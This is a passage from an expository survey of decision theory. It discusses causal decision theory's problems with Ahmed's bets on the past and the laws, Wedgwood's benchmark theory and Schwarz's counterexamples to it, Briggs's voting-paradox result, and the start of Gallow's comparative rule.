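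Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a decision rule that favours putting the sticker on her own present. Gallow objects that if her sister paid $90 to put it on hers, anyone who could see inside the presents would think she was wasting her money. The objection is much like the argument from the friend who has seen inside the opaque box, so it's unlikely to persuade anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

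The state also doesn't include everything the agent knows. Suppose she must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two thirds of the time, or a white coin, which lands tails two thirds of the time. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she neither wins nor loses money. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails.

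If she flips the black coin, she loses $90. If she flips the white coin, the oracle's news was about that coin, so the black one would still have had a two-thirds chance of landing heads, and flipping it would have been worth $30 on average. Gallow calculates that flipping the black coin has a CDT value of $30 − $120 × Pr(black), where Pr(black) is her confidence that she will flip it. So CDT favours the black coin if that confidence is below 25%, and the white coin if it is above 25%. Gallow thinks this instability is a defect in CDT, but that holding "the coin lands tails" fixed wouldn't remove it, because which coin she flips affects whether that is true.

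A soldier who learns from the oracle that he will survive a battle is in a similar position. Suppose armour would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. If he buys it and survives, it probably saved his life. His survival isn't part of the state, even though he knows it in advance.

### Betting on the past and the laws

The agent can't affect the laws of nature or the distant past, so under causal independence both belong to the actual state. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the condition of the universe at any one time settle everything that ever happens. An actual state that includes the laws and the past in full therefore also settles what she will do, leaving no other act to compare within that state. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) presents this as a dilemma: nothing could have happened differently without either a breach of the laws or a change in the universe's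 initial conditions. Any comparison between acts would then need a state that isn't actual.

For most choices, this doesn't matter. The walker with the umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, and rain is consistent with taking the umbrella or leaving it. But the philosopher Arif Ahmed has devised cases in which the payoffs depend on the past and the laws together. In one of them, Betting on the Past, the agent is certain of determinism and must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's condition of the universe, combined with the actual laws, guarantees that she will keep her arm down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives these payoffs:

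| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm is $9 better in each column, and she can't affect the past or the laws. If p is her confidence in P, the CDT value of raising her arm is $11p − $1 and that of keeping it down is $11p − $10, so CDT favours raising it whatever p is. But if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment think she should keep it down, and it's hard to disagree. A two-boxer at least has a 1% chance of finding the million, whereas this agent is certain that she won't win $10.

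The case is also awkward for Gandalf's principle. If P and its negation are states, raising her arm is the better act in both. Anyone who thinks she should keep it down must be comparing $1 in one state with −$1 in the other, which is a level comparison. Suppose we charge her $3 if P is true, whatever she does. Keeping her arm down now guarantees a loss of $2, while raising it still guarantees a loss of $1, so she should raise it, even though the charge doesn't change the differences within each state.

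The $10 can count in CDT because of how Lewis understood counterfactuals. To work out what would have happened if she had raised her arm, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the choice and then imagine a small violation of the actual laws, which he called a miracle. If P is in fact true, it would still have been true given that miracle, and she would have won the bet.

Lewis's account leads to even stranger advice in Ahmed's Betting on the Laws. An agent must assert or deny L, a deterministic theory of physics, and she cares only about saying something true. She is 90% confident in L, and she is equally likely to assert or deny it whether or not it is true. If L is true and she asserts it, she speaks truly. But if she had denied it instead, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial true. If L is true and she denies it, she speaks falsely. She would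 also have spoken falsely if she had asserted it, because that too would have taken a miracle, which would have made L false.

Asserting L would therefore be true only if L is true and she in fact asserts it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Denying L would be true in that case too, and also if L is false, assuming its falsity doesn't depend on her choice. The total probability is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so she should deny a theory she's 90% confident in. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) point out that standard CDT would have people deny Newtonian physics in this way no matter how confident they were in it. They blame the usual account of counterfactuals rather than CDT itself.

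Cian Dorr and others instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if the agent had acted differently, the universe would have started out very slightly differently, and no law would have been broken. Combined with CDT, this gives the intuitive answer to both of Ahmed's cases. But Kment shows that the problem returns if we change the bet. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, would guarantee that she keeps her arm down if combined with the condition the universe was *actually* in yesterday. The payoffs are the same as before. Because the laws would have been the same whatever she did, the proposition's truth value would have been the same too, and CDT again favours raising her arm and losing $1.

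Whether P counts as a state depends on its exact wording. Lewis required every state to be consistent with every available act, and P meets this condition only because it refers to the actual laws, which could in principle be broken. In Gallow's discussion of a bet with the same payoffs, the proposition is instead that the past and the laws of whatever world the agent is in guarantee that she keeps her arm down. That can't be true in any possible world where she raises it, so it isn't a state in Lewis's sense, and raising her arm no longer dominates.

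Raising her arm is now worth −$1 for certain. Keeping it down is worth $1 if she does keep it down. If she in fact raises it, keeping it down would have taken a miracle, the laws wouldn't have guaranteed it, and she would have lost $10. So on Lewis's theory, she should keep her arm down if she is more than 9/11 (about 82%) confident that she will, and raise it if she is less confident.

### Replies to Ahmed's cases

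Joyce defends raising the arm in a version of Betting on the Past where the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain. As Kment reports his argument, if the past and the laws already settle what an agent does, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should deliberate on the assumption that determinism is false. In effect, Joyce holds fixed that both acts are open to the agent. On that assumption she could win $10, and raising her arm is better whether or not she would win it.

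Kment replies that the past could settle what she does by settling that she makes a genuine decision to do it. He also asks what Joyce's reasoning would imply if someone who is very confident of determinism had to bet on whether it's true:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If she considered only the case where she has a real choice, she would bet against determinism to gain $1 and would almost certainly lose $1,000,000. This seems a decisive objection to ignoring determinism altogether, at least when the payoffs depend on whether determinism is true.

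Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but ignore some of them. In their example, Simone believes in determinism and can bet on a proposition H about the past, which she is 99% confident is true. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if it isn't. But H and the laws together guarantee that she won't bet. Ordinary CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, even though she can't win it without breaking a law of nature.

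Sandgren and Williamson's rule has three steps:

1. Discard every combination of an act and a state that the agent knows would violate the actual laws.
2. For each act, rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to one.
3. Calculate the CDT value of each act with these new probabilities.

If Simone bets, the only outcome left is losing $10, so she should refuse. In Betting on the Past, raising the arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1, so the agent should keep it down. In Newcomb's problem, someone who merely believes in determinism doesn't know which combinations would break a law, so she discards none of them and takes both boxes. The rule therefore holds the actual laws fixed only where the agent can tell which outcomes they exclude. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether an agent should also discard outcomes that an oracle has told her won't happen.

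Their rule has trouble when a bet combines P with an ordinary fact, such as the result of a coin toss. Kment supposes that a coin tossed yesterday had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. If the agent raises her arm, P is certain to be false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she keeps it down, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. She should therefore keep it down. But each act could win or lose without violating the laws, so on Kment's reading of the rule she discards nothing. Raising her arm then has a value of 0.6p + 0.4, where p is her confidence in P, which is higher than the value of 0.6p for keeping it down. Sandgren and Williamson also acknowledge that their rule doesn't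 solve Betting on the Laws, and they suggest further changes for that case.

Kment's theory holds fixed every fact that the choice doesn't causally affect, including the laws and the whole past. He compares ignoring these facts to wishful thinking. An act's "real value" is the value of its outcome in a possible world where all these facts are as they actually are. If the facts rule the act out, no such world exists, and the act doesn't have a real value. Kment therefore has the agent evaluate each act assuming that the unaffected facts allow it.

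If she is certain that those facts settle what she does, assuming that they allow an act is the same as assuming that she does it. Her values then match EDT's, and she keeps her arm down. If she is certain that they leave every act open, her values match CDT's. Otherwise, her values are a weighted average of the two. Kment's theory holds more fixed than any other reply, but it still requires level comparisons under determinism, because no state then allows more than one act. The agent has to compare how good one act is in some states with how good another act is in different states.

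The theory also changes what she should do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she's certain that earlier facts make her choice 99.99% likely without settling it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she's certain that they settle it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Critics find it implausible that such a small change in her beliefs should make such a large difference. Kment replies that the same change makes an equally large difference to how confident she should be that the box is full, on the assumption that the facts leave it possible for her to take only that box.

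Even a slight suspicion of determinism is enough to change her choice. Suppose that she is as likely to take one box as two and that the predictor is 99% accurate, whether or not earlier facts settle her choice. On Kment's formula, she should take one box if she is more than about 0.2% confident that earlier facts do settle it. Very few people could be about 99.8% confident that determinism is false, so on Kment's theory nearly everyone should take one box. Many causal theorists will see this as a serious drawback, even though the theory gives the right answer to Ahmed's bets.

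Gallow tries to hold the laws and the past fixed without giving up two-boxing. His examples have simpler payoffs than Ahmed's. In Betting on a Miracle, the agent is certain that no law of nature is ever violated.

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should take Bet A, since she already knows which column is actual. But on Lewis's account, if she takes Bet A, Bet B would have required a miracle and paid her $11. If she takes Bet B, Bet A would have required a miracle and paid her nothing. Bet B seems better either way, so CDT favours it. This time, Gandalf's principle gives the right answer and CDT gives the wrong one, because Lewis's counterfactuals assess the bet she declines in a column she knows isn't actual. Gallow's parallel bet on the initial conditions of the universe causes the same problem for anyone who lets the past vary.

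Gallow wants to say that if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, the initial conditions would have been the same, and yet something would have been different. Under determinism, these claims are inconsistent with the standard rule that if two things would each have been true, anything that follows from them together would also have been true. Since the laws and the initial conditions together imply everything that actually happened, the rule would mean that nothing would have been different. Gallow rejects the rule. CDT then favours Bet A in both cases, because neither the initial conditions nor the absence of law violations depends on what the agent chooses.

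This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because an agent can control a combination of facts without controlling any of them separately. In Gallow's example from quantum mechanics, an agent can prepare two photons in either of two ways before they reach a filter. Each photon has a 50% chance of passing through, whichever way she prepares them. But the chance that both pass is 41% if she makes their polarisations match, and 9% if she makes them differ. So even if an agent can't affect the past or the laws, it doesn't follow that she can't affect whether the two together guarantee that her arm stays down.

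McNamara also defends CDT in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. According to Gallow, McNamara thinks that in bets like Ahmed's, we needn't hold either the laws or the initial conditions fixed when we ask what would have happened. Keeping the arm down would then win $1 and raising it would lose $1, so CDT gives the intuitive answer.

Of these replies, Gallow's fits Wedgwood's view best. It lets the agent compare Bet A with Bet B in the column she knows is actual, without supposing that the past or the laws would have been different. But then we can't treat the actual state as a single description that would have been true as a whole whatever she did. She can hold the laws fixed, and she can hold the initial conditions fixed, but she can't infer what the two together imply about her choice.

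## Benchmark theory: scoring each act against a standard for its state

Wedgwood rejects CDT because of a case that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, even though CDT follows Gandalf's principle and recommends two-boxing. His own rule scores each act against a standard, or *benchmark*, for the state, and he has adopted the name *benchmark theory* for it.

### The Psychopath Button

In Egan's case, an agent can press a button that kills every psychopath. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live with them than die. She is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button, and that if she doesn't press it, she isn't one. Pressing the button doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so whether she is one is part of the state.

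| | She is a psychopath | She isn't a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

If p is her confidence that she is a psychopath, the CDT value of pressing is −90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 100p, and the CDT value of not pressing is 0. CDT favours pressing if p is below 10%. It could easily be that low, since an agent who doubts that she'll press the button will also doubt that she is a psychopath. But if she presses it, she'll have nearly conclusive evidence that she is killing herself. Egan and Wedgwood think she should not press the button. EDT, which values pressing at −90, also recommends not pressing, but Wedgwood has already rejected EDT because of Newcomb's problem.

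Schwarz describes a case with the same pattern in which the payoffs are money. The agent chooses between a white box and a black box. The white box has a 50% chance of containing $1,000,000 and otherwise contains $1, so CDT values it at $500,000.50, far more than the black box could hold. But choosing the white box would reveal that a predictor has almost certainly put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one.

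Some philosophers deny that the Button is a new problem for CDT. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Schwarz objects that CDT wouldn't lead a rational agent to decide to press. As she leans towards pressing, she becomes more confident that she is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse, and leaning away has the opposite effect. If her confidence that she is a psychopath tracks her confidence that she'll press, the two acts are tied when both confidence levels are 10%, and she is left undecided.

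Being undecided is better than pressing, but it's an odd outcome if not pressing is clearly right. And the Button does differ from Newcomb's problem in one respect. A two-boxer who assumes she'll take both boxes still expects two-boxing to be $1,000 better than one-boxing, whereas an agent who assumes she'll press the button expects pressing to be 90 worse than not pressing.

Richard Jeffrey's notion of *ratifiability* captures this difference. An act is ratifiable if no other act has a higher CDT value on the assumption that one chooses it. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but neither act is ratifiable in the Button:

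| | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that she presses | −90 | 0 |
| Assuming that she doesn't press | +10 | 0 |

According to Schwarz, adding a ratifiability requirement to CDT was a popular response to such cases in the early 1980s. Philosophers still work on the idea. For example, *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz‑Serafinowicz 2023) applies a minimal version to decisions about whether to gather free evidence. But if only ratifiable acts are rational, the agent with the button can't choose rationally. Wedgwood finds this implausible because not pressing seems perfectly rational. *Tournament Decision Theory* considers a looser rule that permits every act when none is ratifiable, and so would permit her to press.

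### Why use probabilities conditional on the act?

Wedgwood thinks CDT goes wrong in the Button by using the unconditional probability that the agent is a psychopath. He argues that we should always evaluate a choice using probabilities conditional on making it, and he supports this by comparing choices with beliefs.

A person's evidence might make it almost certain that the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" is true of her. It would still be irrational for her to believe it, because she would then believe that it's raining, and the second half would be false. Wedgwood explains this by saying that the purpose of reasoning about what to believe is to *believe* the truth. She should therefore be guided by the proposition's probability given that she believes it, which here is very low. Likewise, an act might have a wonderful outcome if she did it without choosing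 to, but not if she chose it. So she should ask how good each act is likely to be given that she chooses it.

Wedgwood considers a rival explanation, closer to CDT, on which a belief should be guided by the probability that the proposition *would* be true if one believed it. He objects that such probabilities might not form a coherent set of degrees of belief, whereas conditional probabilities can.

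Wedgwood's comparison with belief doesn't fully extend to the Psychopath Button case. Believing that one doesn't believe in the rain makes the belief false, and in his practical example the choice itself prevents the wonderful outcome. CDT already accounts for such effects. But pressing the button is only evidence that the agent is a psychopath, and a causal theorist can accept everything Wedgwood says about belief while denying that this evidence should count. The intuition that the agent shouldn't press is a better argument for using conditional probabilities than the comparison with belief.

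### The rule and its results

Write b(K) for the benchmark in state K. Wedgwood's rule ranks acts by

benchmark score of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × [V(A, K) − b(K)].

When there are only two acts, he sets b(K) halfway between their values in K. In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the opaque box is full and $500 if it's empty. In both states, one-boxing falls $500 short of the benchmark and two-boxing exceeds it by $500. Their scores are therefore −$500 and +$500 however accurate the predictor is, so the agent should take both boxes.

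In the Button, the benchmark is −45 if she is a psychopath and +5 if she isn't. If we treat her near-certainties as certainties, the results are:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 | −45 |
| Don't press | +45 | −5 | −5 |

She shouldn't press. Both scores are negative because each act is evidence that the other would be better, but the loss from pressing would be much larger.

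The rule follows Gandalf's principle. If we add a constant to the value of every act in one state, the benchmark for that state rises by the same amount, so no score changes. The sponsor who pays $1,000,000 if the opaque box is empty therefore changes EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem but not Wedgwood's. If the choice provides no evidence about the state, subtracting the benchmarks lowers every act's CDT value by the same amount, so the rule ranks the acts as CDT does.

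When there are only two acts, A and B, and the benchmark in each state is halfway between their values, A's score is half the amount by which the agent expects A to beat B, assuming she chooses A. Gallow points out that David Barnett's later rule gives the same results in these cases, as does Gallow's own.

Wedgwood's recommendation in the Button case depends on the size of the reward. Killing all the psychopaths is originally worth 10 if the agent isn't a psychopath. Schwarz's blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* raises this value to 100. Pressing still scores −45, but not pressing now scores −50, so she should press. Schwarz finds this strange because, if the reason not to press is that pressing will almost certainly kill her, it shouldn't matter how much she would value a world without psychopaths if she weren't one.

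Wedgwood can't avoid this by adjusting the benchmark. If the reward is exactly 90, each act is evidence that the other would have been 90 better. The acts are then symmetric in their differences within states, so a rule that uses only these differences and the conditional probabilities has no basis for preferring either act. But pressing means almost certain death and not pressing means carrying on as before, and most people who refuse to press at a reward of 10 would surely refuse at 90 too. This suggests that the intuition behind the Button is partly about levels, which are irrelevant under Gandalf's principle.

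### Regret, relief and the average

The benchmark could instead be the value of the best act in each state. An act's score then measures how far it falls short of that value, which Wedgwood calls *regret*. If the benchmark is the value of the worst act, the score measures how far an act exceeds it, which he calls *relief*.

Wedgwood takes the idea of regret from the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who based a theory of choice on it in 1982. In their theory, people compare what they get in a state with what another act would have given them in that state, and they anticipate regretting or rejoicing over the difference. Wedgwood notes that his halfway benchmark is in effect equivalent to their measure when there are two acts. But Loomes and Sugden were mainly trying to describe how people choose, and they allowed large regrets to carry disproportionate weight. Wedgwood's rule counts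 differences in proportion to their size and uses probabilities conditional on the act.

He rejects relief because of cases like the Button, where each act is evidence that it is the worse of the two. Neither act then provides any relief, so the rule ranks them equally, even though one would be a much worse mistake than the other.

Regret fails in the opposite kind of case, where choosing either act is evidence that it is the better one. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent chooses between two boxes. If a predictor foresaw that she would choose box A, the predictor put $10,000 in it and left box B empty. If the predictor foresaw that she would choose box B, the predictor put $1,000 in it, left box A empty, and also paid $1,000,000 into her bank account yesterday.

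| | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Choose B | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Whichever box she chooses, she'll be almost certain that it was the better one, so neither choice involves any regret. Yet choosing A gains her $10,000 and choosing B only $1,000. Here are the scores for both cases, treating the predictor as certain to be right:

| Benchmark | Press | Don't press | Box A | Box B |
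|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best act (regret) | −90 | −10 | $0 | $0 |
| Worst act (relief) | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Average | −45 | −5 | $5,000 | $500 |

Unlike a benchmark set at the best or worst act, the average separates the acts in both cases. A benchmark a quarter of the way up from the worst act would separate them too, so Wedgwood's argument rules out the two extremes without singling out the midpoint. The midpoint does have the advantage of treating gains and losses equally, since doing 10 better than the other act adds as much to an act's score as doing 10 worse takes away.

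His rule recommends box A, although people who choose B end up about $991,000 richer. EDT recommends B. Bassett, who discusses a case with the same structure, thinks either choice is rational. Two-boxers have little reason to find A objectionable, since whether the million was in the bank was settled before the agent chose. But it's much less obvious that she *must* take A, since each box is the better one if she chooses it.

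### Adding terrible options

The halfway benchmark is only defined for two acts, and the obvious extension is to average over every available act. Wedgwood shows why this doesn't work. Suppose the agent must take either the left or the right of two boxes, and a nearly perfect predictor has filled them as follows:

| | Predicted left | Predicted right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | $100 | $1,000 |
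| Take the right box | $120 | $500 |

With only these two acts, taking the left box scores −$10 and taking the right box scores −$250. Wedgwood is happy with this result and thinks choosing the right box would be managing the news. He admits many of the philosophers he asked disagree.

But an agent always has other options, most of them terrible. For example, she could commit a serious crime in a way that guarantees her arrest, or give all her money to the politician she most despises. Suppose she has two such options, each as bad as losing D dollars in either state. The benchmarks become $55 − D/2 if the predictor predicted the left box and $375 − D/2 if he predicted the right box. The left box now scores $45 + D/2 and the right box $125 + D/2, so she should take the right box, however large D is.

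If many more options like these are available, they dominate the average and make the benchmark nearly the same in both states. Subtracting it then makes almost no difference to the ranking, and the rule compares $100 for the left box with $500 for the right, just as EDT does. The mere availability of foolish options therefore makes the theory sensitive to levels, which it was designed to ignore.

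Schwarz produces a similar reversal in the Button by adding one option. It is worth −210 if the agent is a psychopath and −10 if she isn't, and choosing it is no evidence of whether she is one. This lowers the benchmarks for those two states to −100 and 0. Pressing now scores +10 and not pressing scores 0, so under benchmark theory she should press the button because a worse option is available.

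Wedgwood agrees that such options shouldn't matter, so he leaves out any act that the agent is virtually certain she'll never choose, and any act that another act dominates. Dominance here includes weak dominance, where the other act is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The benchmark is the average of the remaining acts. This removes the terrible options and Schwarz's extra option, and restores the original advice in both cases.

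### Can the rule exclude dominated acts?

Leaving out acts that the agent won't choose doesn't help much, because we can stipulate that she is unsure whether she will choose them. Schwarz adds that Wedgwood can't assume that a rational agent is certain she will never choose irrationally. If she already knew which acts were irrational and could discard them, she wouldn't need the rest of the theory.

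So most of the work falls on the exclusion of dominated acts, and Schwarz has a case in which the rule would otherwise choose one. The agent can press a red button, a green button or neither. Her duplicate twin faces the same choice in another room, and she is confident that the twin will do the same as her. Her own payoffs are:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
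| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Pressing neither button guarantees $60, and pressing green always pays less. The average values in the three columns are $40, $30 and $100. If we treat her confidence in the twin as certainty, pressing red scores −$35, pressing green −$30 and pressing neither −$40. Green scores highest, so under Wedgwood's rule without the exclusion, she should press green, even though she will almost certainly get nothing.

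Excluding green doesn't improve the advice much. Only red and neither are left, with benchmarks of $32.50 if the twin presses red and $130 if the twin presses neither. Red scores −$27.50 and neither −$70, so on this theory she should press red. This will almost certainly get her $5 when she could have had $60 for sure. Wedgwood could reply that if she presses neither button, her twin has probably done the same, and she has missed out on $200. The reasoning is the same as for the left and right boxes, but the guaranteed $60 makes the conclusion harder to accept.

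Schwarz mainly objects that excluding dominated acts contradicts the idea behind the rule. If comparing each act with its benchmark is the right way to measure its merits, and green comes out best, it's hard to see why we may ignore green. A theorist also can't assume at the outset that choosing a dominated act is irrational, since many philosophers favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Taken literally, the exclusion also leaves only one act in that problem, with nothing to compare it with.

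*Tournament Decision Theory* calls the exclusion ad hoc and points out that EDT would also recommend two-boxing if we first removed every dominated act. We can normally ignore foolish options because including them makes no difference, but here we would ignore them because including them leads to bad advice.

Wedgwood anticipates the charge. In a choice between just two acts, a dominated act always loses to the act that dominates it, whatever the benchmark and the probabilities, provided no probability is zero. He thinks this makes it natural to discard dominated acts. But it shows only that green would lose to "neither" if they were the only two options. Adding red reverses their order, and if results for pairs of acts can override the full comparison, the theory needs a reason why they do so only in cases of dominance.

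Bassett has raised another problem with excluding *weakly* dominated acts. Suppose two people each write "yes" or "no", and each wins $10 if both write "yes" but nothing otherwise. Writing "no" is weakly dominated. But if both write "no", neither could have done better by changing their own answer, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Wedgwood would have to say that both players were irrational, even if each was certain of what the other would write. Excluding only acts that are worse in every state would be easier to justify.

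R. A. Briggs found a way around the exclusion of dominated acts, even if that exclusion is justified. We can add a state of negligible probability in which the dominated act does best. In the twin case, we can suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a sponsor pays $100 for pressing green, while pressing neither still pays $60 and pressing red pays nothing. Nothing now dominates green, and the scores hardly change, so the rule requires the agent to press green. *Tournament Decision Theory* objects that such a trivial change in the payoffs shouldn't turn an act that was excluded as too foolish to consider into a required one.

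Another of Schwarz's cases doesn't involve dominance at all:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $0 | $10 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $5 | $5 | $0 |

Pressing either button will almost certainly pay $10, and pressing neither will pay nothing. The benchmarks are $5, $5 and −$10, so each button scores +$5 and pressing neither scores +$10. Under benchmark theory, the agent should therefore press neither button, apparently because she would have lost $40 by pressing green when her twin pressed neither. Schwarz thinks this verdict is clearly wrong. The case is probably his most damaging, since Wedgwood's exclusion doesn't apply and following the advice costs the agent $10 for no evident reason.

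Wedgwood also sketches a more cautious way to handle several options. The agent takes each subset of the remaining acts in turn and uses the average value of its acts as the benchmark. She discards any act that is never best on these benchmarks, and repeats this until she can't discard any more. In Schwarz's case, she discards nothing. Pressing neither is best if the benchmark is the value of pressing green, pressing green is best if it's the value of pressing red, and the two buttons tie for best if it's the value of pressing neither. So she may press either button, but she may also press neither and get nothing.

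### Three boxes and the menu

Many decision theorists accept a principle called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If the rational choice between A and B is A, then adding a third option, C, shouldn't make B the rational choice instead. Wedgwood's rule is bound to violate this principle, as he shows with three boxes:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Probability of state 2 if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
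| Box A | $0 | $900 | 90% |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 90% |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 10% |

He applies the rule to each pair of boxes, as if the third weren't available:

| Available boxes | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A +$305, B −$305 | A |
| B and C | B −$710, C −$810 | B |
| A and C | A −$405, C +$45 | C |

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever box the rule selects from the three, one of the others would beat it in a choice between the two.

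Box C weakly dominates box A, so Wedgwood's exclusion removes A from the full menu and the rule selects B, even though A would beat B if C weren't available. Without the exclusion, the benchmarks for the two states are about $667 and $900. A scores about −$67, B about −$677 and C −$510, so the rule selects A, which is never better than C and is $900 worse in state 2.

Wedgwood doesn't think the principle is a requirement of rationality. Choosing between A and B is a different situation from choosing among all three boxes, and nobody can be in both at once, so an agent only needs a ranking for the choice she actually faces. If an act's merit depends on how it compares with the available alternatives, we should expect its merit to change when the alternatives do.

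He does accept a weaker principle. If someone choosing from all three boxes starts by considering only two, she should rank those two the same way as when she considers all three. His rule satisfies this principle because the full menu fixes the benchmarks, so they stay the same while she thinks about part of it.

Bassett argues that Wedgwood is inconsistent, because he relies on the principle to dismiss the terrible options and then rejects it for the boxes. Wedgwood answers that only options worth taking seriously should affect the benchmark. This answer is consistent, but it makes his defense depend entirely on excluding the other options. Schwarz agrees with Wedgwood that extra options can sometimes matter. His objection concerns particular cases where they obviously shouldn't, and rejecting the general principle doesn't resolve those cases.

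Cyclic choices can also be exploited. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. Wedgwood's choices between pairs of boxes follow this pattern. Wedgwood could reply that an agent who foresees the trades is choosing from all three boxes, and that each trade may give her new evidence about the state. The first reply doesn't apply to an agent who doesn't foresee the next offer, but she would lose money only if her probabilities after each trade still supported the next one.

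### Acts as voters

Briggs argues that these difficulties are unavoidable. In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), Briggs treats a decision rule as a voting rule in which the agent's possible future selves, one for each act she might choose, vote on the acts. The self who has chosen A believes what the agent would believe on learning that she had chosen A, and rates every act by its expected value given those beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxing self is confident that the opaque box is full and the two-boxing self is confident that it's empty, but both prefer two-boxing.

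*Tournament Decision Theory* restates Briggs's result in terms of two conditions:

- **Pareto:** if every future self rates A at least as highly as B, and at least one rates it higher, the rule ranks A above B.
- **Self-sovereignty:** the ranking of A and B depends only on the ratings given by the self who has chosen A and the self who has chosen B.

No rule that ranks the acts in every decision problem can satisfy both. A perfect predictor and three acts are enough to show this:

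| | Ratings if she chooses A | Ratings if she chooses B | Ratings if she chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Act B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Act C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The selves who have chosen A and B both prefer A to B. If the self who has chosen C agreed with them, Pareto would put A above B. By self-sovereignty, that self's preference can't affect how A ranks against B, so A must be above B even if that self disagrees. The same reasoning puts B above C, because the selves who have chosen B and C both prefer B, and C above A, because the selves who have chosen C and A both prefer C. No ranking can satisfy all three.

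The three theories violate different conditions. EDT ranks each act by the rating it gets from the self who has chosen it, so it satisfies self-sovereignty. It violates Pareto in Newcomb's problem, where both selves prefer two-boxing but EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT ranks each act by the average of all the selves' ratings, weighted by how likely the agent thinks she is to become each self. It satisfies Pareto as long as she gives every act some chance of being chosen. But it violates self-sovereignty, because changing the beliefs of the self who has chosen C can change how A ranks against B.

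Benchmark theory without the exclusion satisfies self-sovereignty, because an act's score depends only on how the self who has chosen it rates the available acts. But it violates Pareto in Schwarz's first twin case, where all three future selves would rather have pressed neither button than the green one.

Commenters on the forum post *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’* disagreed about whether the result survives if the selves can express how strongly they prefer one act to another. Allowing such information avoids Kenneth Arrow's similar theorem about voting. It doesn't help here, because no rule can meet both conditions, however it uses the sizes of the ratings.

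Briggs uses the tickle defence to argue that the conflict rarely matters in practice. When that defence works, the agent's future selves all agree, and every plausible rule leads to the same choice.

Wedgwood responds by rejecting the Pareto condition. In his view, all that matters is how strong the case for each act is on the assumption that the agent chooses it, so it doesn't matter what she would think of that act if she had chosen a different one. He compares this to a deliberation, in which the most persuasive candidates win, rather than an election, in which they need the most votes.

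But Wedgwood also excludes dominated acts, and dominance guarantees the kind of unanimity that he says doesn't matter. That exclusion doesn't rule out pressing green in the twin case with the sponsor. Nothing dominates pressing green, because of the one-in-a-billion chance of $100, but all three future selves still expect to do better by pressing neither button. Even the self who has pressed green expects almost nothing from it and knows she could have had $60. Pareto would rule green out, but Wedgwood needs some other reason to do so.

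## Later rules that rank acts by differences within states

Benchmark theory works best when there are only two acts. With three or more, its standard for each state depends on all the available acts, which causes most of its strange recommendations. Later rules keep Wedgwood's two main ideas, comparing acts within a state and using probabilities conditional on the act, but they compare acts two at a time.

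### News about the world and news about the act

Gallow thinks Lewis's complaint about managing the news fails to distinguish two kinds of news. By choosing an act, an agent can learn how good the world already is, and also how much better or worse her act makes things than another act would have. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem gives the first kind of news, because it indicates that the opaque box is full. Pressing the Psychopath Button gives the second kind, because it indicates that pressing will kill her. EDT counts both kinds, while CDT ignores both. Gallow thinks a rational agent should ignore the first and count the second.

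For two acts A and B, he defines

I_A(A, B) = Σ Pr(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)].

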